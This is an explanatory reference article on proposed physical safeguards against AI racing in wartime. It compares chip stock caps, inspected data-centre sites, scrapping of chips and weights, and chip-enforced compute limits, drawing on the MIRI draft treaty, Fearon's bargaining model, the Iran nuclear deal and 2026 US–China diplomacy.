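# Physical safeguards against AI racing in wartime

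## Why war strains limits on AI, and what a physical safeguard is

Physical safeguards against AI racing in wartime are proposed measures to slow a state that goes to war, abandons an agreement limiting AI development and tries to build what the agreement forbids. Racing means that each rival keeps developing more powerful AI because it expects the other to do the same. Governments usually enforce arms agreements with declarations, inspections and the threat of penalties, which all work less well between enemies. A physical safeguard is meant to keep working after the inspectors leave. No state has adopted one for AI, so the evidence comes from engineering studies, arithmetic, models of incentives and the history of arms control in other fields.

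### Chips and training compute

AI development depends on hardware to an unusual degree. Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, as computers process a huge amount of data. Using the finished model is called inference. Both training and inference run on AI chips, specialised processors that data centres link together by the thousand.

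This dependence makes it possible to check compliance with an agreement by counting chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They argue that verification is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

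Their main limit applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The number of chips affects how quickly a state can reach a given total, so in principle a small cluster running for a year can do the work of a large one running for a month. A ceiling on training compute therefore restricts what a state does with its chips, while a cap on the number of chips restricts how fast it could do other work with them.

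The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have exceeded it. The draft also requires that any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents be kept in a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and it lets inspectors count different chips on one scale. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

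Better algorithms complicate the counting of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a training run that was just out of reach when two states signed an agreement would need one twenty-seventh of the compute three years later. A stock of chips that looked harmless at the signing becomes more useful to a state that breaks the agreement, even if no chips are added, and war may come long after the signing. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as hardware, though research is much harder to see from outside than a data centre.

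### What war does to a promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight, given that war harms both sides and they could in principle agree on the outcome beforehand. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A bargain that both sides prefer to war may be out of reach because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later.

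He illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both lived than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Tit-for-tat, the usual remedy for cheating in a long relationship, does not work here because it relies on the victim retaliating in the next round, and a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

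Fearon also gives the argument in a simple model. States A and B dispute something worth 1, and a peaceful deal gives A the share x. Let f be A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first, and s its lower chance if B strikes first. War costs A the amount a and B the amount b. A prefers the deal to attacking only if x is larger than f − a, and B prefers it only if x is smaller than s + b. Some value of x satisfies both only if

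f − s < a + b.

For peace to hold, the advantage of moving first must be smaller than the combined cost of fighting. If f is 0.7, s is 0.4 and each side's cost is 0.2, any share between 0.5 and 0.6 can keep the peace. If f rises to 0.75 and s falls to 0.25, no share can.

Fearon was explaining how wars start, but his reasoning extends fairly well to a limit on AI during a war. Striking first becomes breaking the limit first, and the losses to weigh are those a state suffers for breaking it. In peacetime these are considerable: sanctions, lost trade, the distrust of other governments, and a rival that drops the limit too. Once two states are at war, they have already suffered most of these losses, because the enemy has imposed its sanctions and trust is gone. The possible gain has also grown, because a more capable AI system might help decide the war. A state that sincerely agreed to the limit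 in peacetime may therefore no longer find it worth keeping.

A government's estimate of the gain depends on what it believes about advanced AI. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, opposes the race between the United States and China but accepts that second place could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered military dominance. A government that believes this is in much the same position as the gunslinger.

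Competition over AI can also lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of the commitment problem. A state that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can, because its rival cannot make a binding promise to show restraint later.

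None of this makes breakout certain, where a party abandons the limit, openly or in secret, to build what it forbids. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often rules out every bargain. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about that advantage, he found none who reasoned that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so aggravate other causes of war. War probably weakens the case for keeping an AI limit in a similar way, without eliminating it. A state at war may still fear nuclear escalation or need the goodwill of a neutral supplier. And if it expects the fighting to end within weeks, it has little use for a model that will take a year to build.

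A physical safeguard affects that last consideration by delaying the gain, perhaps until it is no longer worth the effort. The safeguard cannot restore the penalties that war has used up.

### Consent and cost

Many proposed limits on AI, including pledges, declarations of chip holdings and inspections, work only while the state they bind keeps cooperating. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware by hand. It argues that they could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That seems right for peacetime, but a state at war may not care whether anyone notices such a run, and it can quickly expel the inspectors.

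Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". They rely on export controls to counter overt violations, then on diplomacy and sanctions, and finally on other means of disrupting the offender's project. They also assume that the United States and China lead the enforcing coalition together. Their plan is least able to handle a war between those two countries, because it would set the enforcers against each other.

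A physical safeguard, by contrast, still takes time, material or equipment to overcome after the defector has withdrawn its consent. The natural measure of its strength is breakout time, the time between deciding to break out and possessing the forbidden capability. A large industrial state can eventually overcome any safeguard. Consent still matters, because a state has to agree to a safeguard before anyone can install it, and someone has to check the installation while relations are still good.

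Proposals for AI contain four main designs:

- A stock cap limits how many AI chips a state or a site may hold, so that a defector starts with little.
- A built-in limit is a restriction that the chip itself enforces, such as a ceiling on training compute.
- Compute can also sit outside its owner's control, either in the custody of an international body or several states jointly, or in a place where the rival could easily attack it.
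- Decommissioning is the supervised destruction or permanent disabling of chips, chip factories or model weights.

Choosing among them involves a tradeoff, which Scher and colleagues discuss. One objection to their draft agreement is that it leaves the chips in existence, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If the parties scrapped both the chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues keep the chips to preserve the use of existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop rogue states. But they have in mind a rogue state facing a united coalition, so we can infer little from their optimism about a major power already at war with half of that coalition.

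### Secret preparation and open breakout

A state can defeat a safeguard before a war or during one, and the defences differ. Before a war, it can prepare in secret by hiding chips from the count, storing spare parts, keeping an undeclared copy of a model's weights, or having engineers practise removing a lock from a few chips. Inspectors still have access at this stage, and discovery still brings the peacetime penalties, so verification is the main defence. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume from the start that the other is hiding chips.

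Open breakout begins when a state no longer cares whether others see it breaking limits on AI. It can then seize every chip in the country, conscript engineers and give the project priority for electricity. At that point, the project is slowed by shortages of anything the state cannot quickly make, buy or repair, and by any damage its enemy inflicts, rather than by the risk of detection.

Any work a state finishes in secret before a war shortens its breakout time during the war. Some of that work need not violate the agreement. For example, a government has ordinary reasons to employ people who understand chip security, and those people would know where to begin a breakout. Estimates of breakout time that assume an unprepared state are therefore likely to be too long.

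### Two rivals and 100,000 chips

The designs are easier to compare using a hypothetical war between two rival states that have signed an agreement capping training compute. Each state has kept some AI chips for permitted work, such as running existing models. One of them holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, all declared and in data centres on its own territory. On the first day of the war, it expels the inspectors and orders its engineers to train the most capable model they can. Its government can compel its companies to help and no longer cares about its reputation as a treaty partner.

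The stock is 6,250 times the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft and would cost roughly $3 billion at the 2025 price. Unrestrained, the chips could exceed the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within a day, though the capability the state wants may need far more compute than that.

Each design changes the state's position on that first morning. Under a strict stock cap, it would have far fewer chips. With built-in limits, it would have all 100,000, but its engineers would first have to defeat the restrictions. If the chips were abroad, or within easy reach of the enemy's missiles, the state might lose them before it could use them. After decommissioning, it would have to make or buy chips, and perhaps build the factories first.

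### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits compute, and all the measures governments have announced need continued consent.

In September, the United States and China announced, in near-identical statements, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct line for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

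After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry was vaguer, speaking of keeping AI under human control but mentioning no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides followed it fully, the understanding would cover only how their militaries use AI, so each could still build whatever it likes.

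The existing restrictions on compute between the two countries are ones that Washington imposes on China. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, though Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne, says China has ordered few while it builds up its own chip industry. Such export controls may shrink a rival's stock of chips, but they are not an agreed limit and do not restrict the chips of the state that imposes them.

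Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nothing in it legally compels the companies to change their behaviour, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Its author, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, objects that the text relies on the words "believe" and "should". On 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

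A wider agreement looks further off. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington planned to press the other members of the G20 group of large economies not to create new AI oversight bodies. That matters for any design that would hand chips to an international custodian. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to adopt a compact on AI when it meets in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the compact's four proposed safeguards as human control, transparency from developers, independent assessment and public benefit, none of which is a cap on compute.

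Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. They suggested reaching the agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. A line for reporting AI incidents belongs in that first stage.

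## The case for fewer chips: stock caps, inspected sites and scrapping

The case for limiting hardware directly is that a state cannot race with chips it does not have. This approach suits wartime because it does not depend on the state's cooperation once the fighting starts. Expelling inspectors does not give a government more computing power. If it enters the war with few chips, it has to make or buy more, and its enemy can try to prevent both.

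The case is stronger because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print their circuits, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory they need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories do all the logic fabrication for AI chips, though he said this was hard to test. A belligerent cut off from these suppliers would struggle to find others. However, China's domestic supply chain is growing, so a shortage would probably affect China less each year.

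Some analysts reject the whole approach. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, says that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says states compete over the compute, chip factories and talent that go into it. It also argues that China gains from slowing everyone else down because China is behind in models and hardware. The first argument works against a cap on "AI", which nobody knows how to count, but much less well against a cap on chips, which are among the inputs NIPP lists and have serial numbers. The second is harder to answer, because an equal cap would set the leader back more than the follower, and the leader may refuse it for that reason alone.

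### What the MIRI draft requires

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed design for limiting hardware. It also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires monitoring of those above 10^22 FLOP, and limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 ceiling and released the weights of many of them. Nobody can take those weights back, but the treaty could still prevent large modifications to the models.

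The hardware rules apply to any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as a group if they sit in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect their machines, or if they work together on one task. Each state has 120 days to find all such groups and bring them into facilities that it declares to the treaty's technical body. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, it must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Owners keep their property, and large data centres can stay where they are.

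The draft also forbids states to destroy chips without oversight, presumably because a state could otherwise report 5,000 chips as scrap and ship them to a hidden site. Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 partly because of how long training would take. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone outside the declared sites could therefore easily train a small model, but training a forbidden one would be impractical. This margin depends on the research ban. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after three years the same 16 chips would need about 27 days to match what now takes them two years.

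A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Electricity use explains much of the difference. Scher notes that an H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a sizeable town. The exact limit is unsettled. In a talk in August 2025, Scher put it at eight H100-equivalents. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses 16 but notes that this is twice what the book called clearly safe.

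None of these rules caps a country's total stock. A state could own 100,000 H100-equivalents, or several million, as long as they were all in declared sites. The state with 100,000 chips in the hypothetical war could therefore have complied fully until the day it expelled the inspectors. The closest thing to a stock cap is a clause that lets the treaty's Executive Council limit annual production of AI chips, so that no party can stockpile enough to break out quickly after withdrawing. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either could block a limit.

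### Gathering chips in inspected sites

Scher and colleagues argue that chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable when they are gathered together. Inspectors can visit a manageable number of buildings, count the chips and confirm that any unsafe ones are switched off. They can also inspect the cables connecting the chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a site with slow links can run existing models but would be very inefficient at training a large new one.

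If a party persists in breaking the treaty, the draft allows other states to sabotage, seize or bomb its hardware as a last resort, which is easier if they know where it is. Scher and colleagues expect this threat to deter violations, since a government has less reason to start a forbidden project if it expects to lose the data centre. They think other states could shut down most data centres without much collateral damage, even near cities. Because today's chips lack the security for reliable remote control, Scher and colleagues see destroying them all as the only feasible alternative to gathering them in known locations.

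In a war, though, gathering chips at inspected sites also helps their owner. A large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, and if a state seized its own inspected sites, the chips would already be installed, powered and cooled. Its engineers might have to replace slow cables, but they would not have to search the country for hardware. Gathering chips may therefore shorten breakout time unless an enemy can reach the site and is willing to attack it. A state with good air defences, or one whose nuclear weapons make others hesitate to attack, would lose much less by consolidating its chips than a weaker state would.

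Some chips may never reach the declared sites. *Is a pause enforceable?*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, summarises a study of eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, which treats detecting hidden capacity as the deciding problem. Scher described how governments that expect inspectors to round up their compute could start cheating by first diverting a little of it, then asking some of their top scientists to join a secret project. A year's warning of the treaty would give them time to build a hidden data centre.

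Even a small gap in the count could matter. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published a plan for the United States and China to keep their chips in audited sites. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says the plan aims to track 98.5 percent of chips. If a country owned ten million H100-equivalents and 1.5 percent of them went untracked, it would have 150,000 outside the count, more than the whole stock in the hypothetical war.

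### Keeping chips or scrapping them

Scher and colleagues accept that scrapping the chips and their supply chain could extend breakout time to a decade or more. A state that broke the agreement would first have to learn to manufacture chips, a slow process that would be hard to hide.

They keep the chips anyway, partly to preserve the use of existing AI. They also think that permission to own and make chips would encourage states to join, since the draft denies both to outsiders. And because they think tracking chips and verifying their use is feasible, they doubt that a longer breakout time clearly justifies shutting everything off. They say they tried to strike a balance but may not have found the best one.

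The argument is reasonable for peacetime, but the draft's withdrawal rules show how much it relies on cooperation. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council approves or permanently disable them. A government that has just gone to war has no reason to wait a year and then give up this hardware. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to pursue its weapons programme and put up with the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger barriers to withdrawal, including kill switches and data centres in third countries, but leave them out of the draft.

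The argument for scrapping chips starts from this weakness. A state that has already destroyed its chips gains nothing by expelling inspectors, because it has no chips left to seize. Its enemy therefore does not have to decide within hours whether to bomb a data centre to stop it from training a model. The protection also does not depend on a lock that engineers might defeat.

Scrapping would be extremely expensive. Scher compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments agreed to phase out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. That market was worth around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing sales with share values exaggerates the gap, but Scher's rough correction still makes the AI industry about thirty times as large. Everyone who uses AI would also lose it, including people whose work poses no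 danger.

States have scrapped valuable weapons before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of their largest warships, and START I, signed in 1991, required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Scher and colleagues cite all three as precedents for parts of their draft. The first two are weaker precedents for total scrapping because the parties kept large fleets and arsenals. The destruction of chemical plants is a closer precedent, but many of the states that owned them had already decided that the weapons had little military use, and few governments believe that about AI chips.

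Halting chip production would cost less than scrapping existing chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose that all countries stop making new AI chips, with optional controls on existing ones. They expected AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early halt would leave most of the future stock unbuilt. A halt would also be fairly easy to verify, because satellite images and electricity use can show that a factory has closed. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles to such checks, whereas they say security features inside chips do not yet have a working prototype.

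A production halt would also weaken a future belligerent over time. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so the stock would gradually shrink without scrapping, though owners who could not buy replacements would probably keep their old chips running longer. The benefit also depends heavily on when the halt begins. Barnett and colleagues made their proposal in July 2025, and the stock has grown with every month of production since then, so a halt would now leave more chips in place. Unless the parties dismantle the closed factories, a state at war can try to reopen them.

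### Limits set by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, written ahead of the summit between Trump and Xi, bases its limits on how long a defector would need to build dangerous AI. It argues that an agreement should leave even a skilled and well-funded team at least two to three years away from it. The author counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or assist in making biological weapons.

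Two main variables determine this distance: the number of chips a state holds and the strength of the best model it may keep. The relationship is easiest to see in a simplified formula. Let W be the work, in chip-days, that separates the best permitted model from the forbidden capability, and let N be the number of chips. Then breakout time T is

T = W / N.

If W is 73 million chip-days, a state with 100,000 chips needs 730 days, or two years, to break out. If permitting a stronger model halved W, the cap would have to fall to 50,000 chips to keep the breakout time at two years. In the proposal's example, an agreement that permitted GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship, with a cap of N chips might offer the same breakout time as one that permitted only Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 with a cap of 2N.

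Nobody can measure W for a capability that does not yet exist, and doubling the chips rarely halves the time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The permitted model also helps with the research, so the proposal argues that progress speeds up near the threshold, with the last 20 percent of the way taking less time than the 20 percent before it. The proposal sets such a high target because of this uncertainty, reasoning that it would be better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months.

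The most advanced AI may already be too close to full self-improvement. The author thinks AI could get there in one to two years at the present pace, which is less than the target, and therefore suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5.1. But by the same account, the best open-weight models are only six to eight months behind the leaders, and anyone may already have a copy. Deleting the leading models would therefore set a defector back by only that much progress at the recent pace. The rest of the margin would have to come from much deeper cuts in chips.

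The overseers could also tighten the limits later. They could order the deletion of the best permitted model and fall back on the one before it if someone leaked a more efficient training method, or lower the chip cap if someone released the weights of a model above the limit. A belligerent would ignore such orders, so a wartime safeguard has to rely on whatever margin exists when the war begins. This favours a larger initial margin than a peacetime agreement would need.

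### The caps in the Iran deal

The proposal takes its method from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The other parties wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials had estimated that it would need two to three months.

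The text set separate limits on the material and on the machines that produced it. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A weapon typically uses about 90 percent. Over the same period, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched to that 3.67 percent limit or less. For ten years, it could have no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed for enrichment at its Natanz plant, and all had to be its oldest type. Iran stored the surplus centrifuges under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

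The stock cap was strict. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which only 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235. The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb's worth is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Even if Iran had enriched its entire permitted stock without losing any, it would have needed to process more uranium to reach that amount.

AI chips are like the centrifuges in this comparison because they do the work, and model weights are like the enriched uranium because they store work already done. The cap on enrichment was important because most of the work comes at the start. Making 3.67 percent uranium takes more than half the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a stock of it gives a state a considerable head start, as a strong permitted model would.

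The comparison fails in two ways that matter for setting a cap. Engineers can calculate a centrifuge's output, so the year in the Iran deal was based on fairly well-known quantities, while two or three years in an AI agreement would be closer to a guess. Also, a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, but any number of chips can complete any training run if the state has enough time and the chips keep working, so a chip cap can only slow a defector down.

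### Why some steps are hard to reverse

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. Iran could undo some of its earlier concessions more easily than others, depending on what it had done with the equipment and material. It could take centrifuges out of storage and reinstall them. It had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in late 2015, and could replace this only by enriching more. It had also removed the core vessel of its reactor at Arak and made it unusable by filling the openings with concrete.

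Arms control specialists describe this as a difference in irreversibility. In 2000, the members of the NPT agreed that irreversibility should be a principle of nuclear disarmament, but they did not define it. A state can rebuild almost anything eventually, so the term makes most sense as a matter of degree, which depends on how long a step would take to undo, how much that would cost and how likely others are to notice in time.

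By that measure, switching chips off achieves very little, because the owner can switch them on again. Destroying them achieves more, but only if the owner cannot replace them. Japan scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty but kept its shipyards and naval engineers. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and in 1937 it began to build *Yamato*, one of the two heaviest battleships in history. If two states destroyed their chips but kept the factories, either could rebuild its stock in much the same way.

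Dismantling the factories as well would delay a defector far longer, though how long depends on what it can still buy or convert. Some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips, so the parties would have to either close factories that the rest of the economy relies on or leave each other with trained workers and equipment they could adapt. Taiwan's factories pose a further problem. Taiwan signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, but most states stopped treating it as a party after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971. Taiwan still says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and Scher and colleagues hope for a similar arrangement on AI. A war between the United States and China might well be fought over Taiwan, and whichever side controlled the island afterwards would control any factories still standing.

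Knowledge lasts longer than equipment, but it can fade. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with American bomb designers to argue that designing a bomb takes skill that people learn on the job and cannot fully write down. If the designers retired without training successors, later scientists would have to reinvent some of what they knew. Chip-making also relies heavily on practical skill, so a factory closed for 20 years would probably be much harder to revive than one closed for two. Scrapping might therefore provide the least protection at first, while the old workforce is still available.

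### Deleting weights

A state that destroys half its AI chips loses half its computing power, but it keeps a model until it deletes every copy of the model's weights. Copies are also easy to hide. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Inspectors can watch workers crush a chip and check its serial number against the register. Watching someone erase a drive isn't enough to confirm that a model's weights are gone, because inspectors would also have to establish that no copy exists anywhere else, including copies that a spy or a departing employee took years earlier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that countries might have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, but that verifying this appears difficult.

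Even if every copy of the model were deleted, the people who trained it would remember much of how they did it. Scher and colleagues estimate that around 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Their knowledge would spare a defector many of the original's failed experiments. The defector would still have to pay for another training run, so deletion gains some time, and more if chips are scarce.

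A state with a secret copy could skip that training run, but it would still need chips to use the model on a large scale or train it further. Scrapping chips therefore gives some protection if not every copy is deleted. It gives less if the hidden model can do AI research itself. The same research agenda warns that breakout times may then be very short even with limited compute, so it considers rolling back models as well as chips.

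## The case for limits built into the chips

A limit built into the chips is meant to avoid the problems with two other safeguards. If chips are kept at inspected sites, a state can expel the inspectors and use them immediately, while scrapping the chips would deprive everyone of the use of AI. If the built-in limit worked, the state with 100,000 chips in the hypothetical war could still run its existing models on the first morning, but it could not train the new one it wanted.

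The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces it. The paper is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Rival powers would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted with their AI secrets, so the reports propose giving the job to a device that every side can examine. The device can produce evidence of what a chip has done or enforce rules about what the chip does next. Only enforcement is likely to be much use once a war has started.

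### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

FlexHEG adds two parts to an AI chip. One is the guarantee processor, a small separate computer that monitors the chip's work and can block it. It signs statements about that work with a secret key so that outsiders can check them, and it encrypts data leaving the chip so that only approved devices can read it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, which would let each party search it for hidden flaws.

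The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), favours an interlock, in which all data and instructions reach the AI chip through the guarantee processor. This matters because a single chip in a large, forbidden training run mostly multiplies matrices, as it would in permitted work, so the run can be recognised only by how thousands of chips exchange results. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the interlock into the network interface controller, the component that connects AI chips to the wider data centre network, partly because operators can already replace one maker's version with another's.

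The other part is a secure enclosure around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Without one, an engineer could disconnect the guarantee processor or feed it false readings. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, which deters only an owner who is afraid of getting caught. To bind the owner in future, even in a war, the enclosure has to be tamper-responding, meaning it disables the chip before an intruder can reach the controls.

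In one version, a fine conductor winds through the enclosure's walls while a circuit measures the conductor's electrical properties. Drilling into the wall changes the reading and triggers the response. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and voltage glitches, which are brief electrical disturbances that can make a processor skip a security check. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

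The response erases the secret keys and then destroys the chip. Engineers could add charged capacitors to existing hardware to send a damaging voltage through the chip. Designers of new chips could instead scatter antifuses through the circuitry. These tiny switches close permanently under high voltage and leave the chip unable to run. A more experimental option is nanothermite, which would burn out the critical components.

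Running such an enclosure in a data centre would be difficult. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through but keep tools out. Hardware also fails often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Technicians could not open a self-destructing enclosure to replace a part, so Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare chips inside. A false alarm would destroy at least one chip, worth around $30,000.

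### Counting the compute in a training run

A large run spreads its work over thousands of chips, so no chip can tell from its own activity whether the run has reached the ceiling. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to attach a record of past computation to the data that chips send each other:

1. Each chip switches off for long enough to clear its memory. When it restarts, its interlock creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
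2. As the chip works, the interlock adds its operations to the count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that contributed to the data and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. For sessions already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of the counts is the most computation that could have gone into the data. If the next operation would take the sum above the ceiling, the guarantee processor blocks it.

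The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a cluster normally exchange.

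An owner could try to cheat by stopping a run just below the ceiling, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had vouched for it or if it had existed for a set time. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and the delay is three months, so reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. The delay matters more in wartime, when the auditors have gone. If F is the compute the state wants, L the ceiling and d the delay, the staged route takes roughly

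(F / L) × d.

Under the MIRI draft's much lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the same delay would stretch a 10^26 FLOP run to about 25 years, so the state would do better to attack the lock.

A belligerent could also look for work that the count does not restrict. Petrie and colleagues accept that a developer could train several smaller networks separately, each below the ceiling, and combine them into one system. They expect the result to be weaker than a single large model and suggest lowering the ceiling to compensate. The ceiling also does not limit the use of finished models, so a belligerent could run its best permitted model on all 100,000 chips, including for research into more efficient training.

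### Licences, link limits and location locks

Counting operations across a cluster is the most complicated way to restrict a chip. An operating licence, a signed permission that expires, is much simpler because the chip only has to check a signature and a clock. The expiry is essential because an owner could block a remote "stop" signal, whereas a chip with an expiring licence stops unless it receives a new one. The licence can arrive by any channel, so it works for chips with no internet connection.

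Petrie and Aarne think chipmakers might be able to add a licence check to existing chips by changing the firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Attackers might get past the check with a well-timed voltage glitch. If the chip counts hours of use rather than calendar time, the owner can also leave it idle in peacetime and save the hours for a war.

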